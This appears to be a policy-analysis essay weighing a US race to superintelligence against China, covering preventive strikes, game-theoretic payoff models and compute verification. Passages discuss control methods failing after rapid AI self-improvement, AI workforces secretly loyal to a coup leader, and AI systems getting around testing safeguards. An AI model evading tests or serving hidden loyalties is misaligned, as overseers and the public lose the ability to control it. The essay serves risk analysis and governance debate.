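Delaney's figures also imply a 42% chance of effective sabotage, and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Much of this would fall short of war, because the figures include cyberattacks, which Delaney expects to be far more likely than missile strikes. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, but Delaney is sceptical of MAIM, and they are still high for a project whose purpose is national security.

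Burdette and Demelash (2025) were less worried about war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They judged its probability to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Racing would still be the cause of such a war, but the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe would be reversed, since the attacker would be the state that had won the race and wanted to stop the others from catching up.

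The finished RAND study helps explain the low estimate. According to Import AI, it found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect the first mover's advantage to be decisive, rapid and durable. Supporters of racing expect such an advantage and want their governments to expect it too. The RAND estimate is therefore reassuring mainly to people who think leaders will remain unconvinced by the racing argument.

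James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that ASI could defeat nuclear deterrence at all. He makes the case in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where he uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. It would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together, so even an ASI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

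The defender could also adapt by adding decoys, randomizing its movements and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities. If sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

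This is the most serious objection to the assumption of a decisive advantage, but it does not help supporters of racing. If a modest Chinese arsenal could still deter a United States with ASI, then the American arsenal could deter a China with ASI, and the commission had much less reason to hurry. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might still attack to prevent it.

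In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues weighed whether a state would attack a rival's ASI programme. They saw several reasons for doubt: policymakers tend to dismiss ASI as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they also noted that the United States had risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, an article version of Katzke and Futerman's argument in AI Frontiers. Rendall and colleagues thought an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

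"The Manhattan Trap" also describes how a race could lead to war without anyone deciding to bomb a data centre. Governments might automate nuclear decisions to save time. They might misjudge the balance of power, because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, or enter a crisis unaware that an enemy had already broken into their systems. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. These risks do not depend on ASI defeating nuclear deterrence, so they would remain even if Fearon were right.

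American analysts have begun to discuss preventive attacks too. In one study, CNAS recommended that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The OECD recorded in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) that the study had suggested strikes on Chinese data centres and that critics widely considered the idea reckless. CNAS proposed an exercise rather than a war plan, but it did so in a study that doubted AGI would automatically bring dominance. Data centres have also been attacked in an actual war. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although neither country has nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

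### Losing control after a fast jump

Even if nobody attacks and the project succeeds, people could lose control of ASI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes the danger greater.

Racing to build an AI that gives a decisive military advantage makes losing control of it more dangerous, because a system that could overwhelm a nuclear superpower could also overwhelm the state that built it. The race also makes losing control more likely. The leader's AI would have to beat the rival's best AI as well as its armed forces, so it would have to pull far ahead in a short time. The most plausible way to do this is for AI to speed up AI research. Methods that controlled a weaker system might then fail on one that was many times more capable, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Competition would also draw people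 and resources away from research on control.

The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the point about likelihood depends on a fast jump. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that pulls away gradually would rarely reach a decisive advantage, because its rivals would see defeat coming in time to intervene or steal the technology, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders.

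The footnote's argument therefore depends partly on the danger of war. If nuclear powers are unwilling to attack data centres, a losing state might see defeat coming and do nothing. Advances may also spread slowly when they depend on chips that the leader refuses to sell. Katzke and Futerman concede that gradual progress could be decisive if nobody impeded it. Such a slow lead would be the best case for racing, because it would leave time to make the system safe, as Aschenbrenner hoped.

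But the pace of takeoff would have to fall within a narrow range. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, while a slower one might give the United States no decisive advantage. A lead long enough to allow a safety pause would also give a rival time to realise that it is losing.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the jump to ASI to be fast, and argue that a state only months ahead could make it once it had automated AI research. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one, as Aschenbrenner forecast, a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace. That makes a decisive advantage more plausible. It also means that a state pausing for six months would have to deal with five years' worth of new capabilities in that time, under pressure from a rival moving just as quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence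 Strategy* that officials in this position might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

### Who would command the system?

An ASI that obeyed every order could still harm the country that built it. Supporters of racing want to protect liberal democracy from a Chinese ASI. Katzke and Futerman reply that whoever commanded an American one, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A coup usually needs many people's help, and soldiers can refuse an illegal order. An ASI that always obeyed its operators would remove this check, so the ASI would need to put constitutional principles above their instructions.

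Fearon makes a similar point, though he doubts that ASI would be so powerful. He writes that if AGI did have godlike powers, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. He cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, in which a leader controls an AI workforce that is secretly loyal to one person and may command robots and drones.

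Some of Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to a secret and hurried project, in which the public would have no say in who controlled the AI system or what principles it followed. Congress could oversee a slower and more open project, the government could publish the system's rules, and important orders could require the approval of several independent bodies.

Katzke and Futerman also suggest that ASI may be too powerful for any institution to restrain. If so, openness would not be enough, and the objection would apply to any national project, private company or international body that built ASI. They give little support for this broader claim beyond observing that effective limits on such power "seem incredible". Their narrower claim about haste and secrecy is better supported and is a sufficient objection to a crash programme.

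The original Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample. It was secret and hurried, and it gave the United States a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb without ending American democracy. But atomic bombs cannot replace the officials, soldiers and police whose cooperation a president needs, whereas an ASI might be able to do their jobs.

Supporters of racing can answer that some risk of American tyranny is better than a high risk of Chinese domination. That preference is coherent, but the risk of tyranny still makes victory less valuable, so racing is justified only with a higher chance of keeping control. If losing control is ten times as bad as victory is good, a risk of tyranny that halves the value of victory raises the required chance from about 91% to about 95%.

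## Whether rival states would restrain themselves

A state may race to build ASI even if it accepts that racing is dangerous, because it fears that its rival will build ASI if it does not. In the worst case, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Katzke and Futerman think the race is instead a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to cooperate if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a trust dilemma, rivals can escape the race by giving each other enough confidence that they will hold back. This would not work in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state sure of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

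### The trust dilemma in numbers

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with four payoffs. In this version the American payoff comes first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their printed table has the 0 and the 2 in the opposite order. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, a state that held back alone would get 2, and holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did. The figures fit their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.

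Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if 10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9. The United States should therefore hold back even if it thinks China will probably race. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification, or checking that other states are keeping an agreement, could work even if it were far from perfect.

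The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If a lone racer gets T, the required probability is 1/(11 − T), which rises from 1/9 to 1/2 as T goes from 2 to 9. Once T is above 10, no probability is high enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is about whether winning alone is better than a world in which nobody builds ASI. They say it is worse, because of the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny.

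Citizens might prefer mutual restraint while their leaders, who would command the ASI, prefer to win alone. Tyranny at home would harm the public but not necessarily the leaders. Companies that expect to profit from ASI may also push a government towards racing. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, so their model leaves out these conflicts.

"The Manhattan Trap" also gives an example in which a state rationally builds artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the example, the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. The United States considers Chinese domination at least as bad as loss of control, so it builds ASI because that is the smaller risk.

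In this example, restraint makes sense for the United States only if the chance of China building ASI is below 10%, whereas the payoff table allows a chance of up to 8/9. Part of the difference is that the example counts only one of the three dangers. If all three together left a racing state only a 51% chance of success, the United States could hold back as long as the chance of China building ASI was below 49%. Verification might achieve this, but it would have to be much better than under the payoff table, which requires only a 1/9 chance that China holds back.

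### How bad must loss of control be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put a price on losing control and worked out when states would restrain themselves. Aguirre is one of the authors, so the paper is not independent of the campaign for a moratorium, but its equations are simple enough to check. Two states each choose to race or pause, and four variables determine which is better:

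- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leading state is ahead. Zero means that the two are equal.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of uncontrolled ASI (C):** the harm to both states if the winner loses control. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** doubt about whether and how anyone can build ASI. In the equations, a higher value means that luck matters more and that a lead or extra speed matters less.

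Roussel and colleagues assume that ASI is safe if the winner paused, but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. They based the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure is a reasonable guess, but the surveys covered AI in general, not a race between two states.

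Take equal rivals, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races against one that pauses wins about 82% of the time. The formulas then give a state these expected payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| **Race** | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

If C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both would still prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state should do what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If C is above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

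Losing to the rival is worth zero here, so C measures how much worse loss of control is than subordination. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the two are equally bad, so C is zero, well inside the range where racing prevails. Someone who thinks loss of control means human extinction would choose a much higher value for C.

The thresholds are lower if winning matters less or luck matters more. For equal rivals, the same formulas give:

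| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Racing prevails | Trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

When one state is well ahead, the result may instead be what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader pauses for safety because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees this as its only chance. This complicates Aguirre's proposal that the United States begin with its own pause, because China might respond by speeding up.

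The model has only one round and two players, and it assumes that losing control would be equally bad for both states. Its definition of a pause is a more serious problem. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. This describes careful development better than a moratorium, under which nobody would build ASI.

If pausing really meant not building, a state that paused while its rival raced would have no chance of winning. In the winner-takes-all case, its payoff would be −0.15C, where C is the cost of losing control, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it raced too. Racing would then be the better response to a racing rival however large C was, and there would be no range of C in which both states pause regardless of what the other does. Trust could still support a moratorium, but a high cost of losing control would no longer be enough by itself.

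Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise this cost, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office. Rendall and colleagues found that his administration had shown little concern about whether ASI would be properly aligned, so Washington may well see the cost as lower than it did before.

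### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

The RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) produces a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions, although the paper seems to contradict Katzke and Futerman. In the model, two countries choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The paper defines AGI as technology that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks.

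The first country to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

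If coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 3. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 3, and in a coordination game with the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma if it is above 3. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because in both, the answer depends on whether the dangers outweigh the benefit of coming first.

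Mutual acceleration is stable in both of RAND's cases. Once one country has accelerated, both suffer the harm, and the other cannot reduce it by holding back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments even when cooperation is in their interest.

A second version of the model lets the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large returns in the meantime. If the chance of AGI arriving in a round is 10%, the net gain from racing gets one-ninth as much weight as the returns from steady development. At 50%, the two have equal weight. If the prize exceeds the shared cost, an agreement therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

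The model leaves out countries that see the risks differently, and it assumes the same cost whether one country accelerates or both do. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), added risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and found that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### Is China racing to ASI?

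Whether each state restrains itself depends largely on how likely it thinks the other is to race. The public evidence that China is racing to ASI is thin. Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, searched the commission's 2024 report for evidence of Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

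Lovely also looked at the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which many hawks quote because its goal is world leadership by 2030. Its target was a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, close to an ordinary market forecast. A plan that old is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now, but the commission offered no better evidence.

Rendall and colleagues did not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. Rendall and colleagues also noted that the United States had not consistently behaved like a country in a race, since it had loosened controls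 on chip exports to China.

Some signs suggest that rival states might not restrain themselves. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to ASI with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this plan to argue that a US-only moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

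Wu's plan shows that a major Chinese company wants to build ASI, but not that the state has adopted this goal. The ambitions of OpenAI or Anthropic likewise don't amount to an American national project. But the Chinese government could take over a company's work, and a secret programme would leave little public evidence. An American official could reasonably think it more likely than not that China would hold back if the United States did. That would be more than enough to justify restraint under Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, but not if the United States required the risk of China going ahead to be below 10%.

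### Could each side check on the other?

Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Vaynman's later work with Tristan Volpe found that the problem is smaller when inspectors can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not built into the rest of the economy and armed forces.

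General-purpose AI meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty on AI as a whole. They think ASI is different because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can detect, and nobody would yet be using ASI elsewhere. States could better protect their secrets by keeping ASI training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would provide further checks.

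In a footnote, they concede that this would become harder if better algorithms shrank the training runs or if developers could spread training across many sites. The first now looks like a serious problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had been the main source of recent progress.

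Some of these models advanced the frontier using less than a tenth of Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations, though some may have been closer to the cap under his broader way of counting. He had already conceded that better algorithms might require lower caps.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed treaties that rely on monitoring computation. One of them is the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence, which would let developers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more.

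The disclosure weakens caps on single training runs more than it weakens data-centre monitoring. A company needs chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers as well as the final training run, and Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An ASI project might therefore remain large even if each model it trained was fairly small. But its data centres could look like those of a company that sells AI to the public, and a state might hide a smaller data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

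Since June, Anthropic has responded by proposing a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for regulating large developers' models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and said regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

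Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested basing limits on pretraining loss rather than the size of a training run. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, but not gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems and write code.

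Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose that companies log every job on their chips and let auditors check what share of the computing went into making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and the company uses more of its chips to serve customers. They judge that determined cheating could defeat the basic method, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators monitor similar figures.

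An error of 6% would be low enough for any version of the trust dilemma above if it applied to states, but it applies to companies that open their records. A government with a secret data centre would leave it out of the log. States would still need satellites, intelligence and a count of advanced chips to find undeclared sites. Verification looks feasible for large declared projects but much less certain for small hidden ones, which become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

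### Government positions in autumn 2026

Governments have begun to ask for restraint. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. Testing rules would make loss of control less likely, but they would not show whether a state was secretly building ASI.

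President Trump was less receptive. Rendall and colleagues report that when Amodei and others called for a slowdown that month, he answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. This may be bravado, but a Chinese official who took it literally would conclude that Trump prefers winning alone to mutual restraint, and that belief turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

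Britain made the most concrete diplomatic proposal. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could help them start work on verification, but to end a race they would also have to agree on what neither may build.
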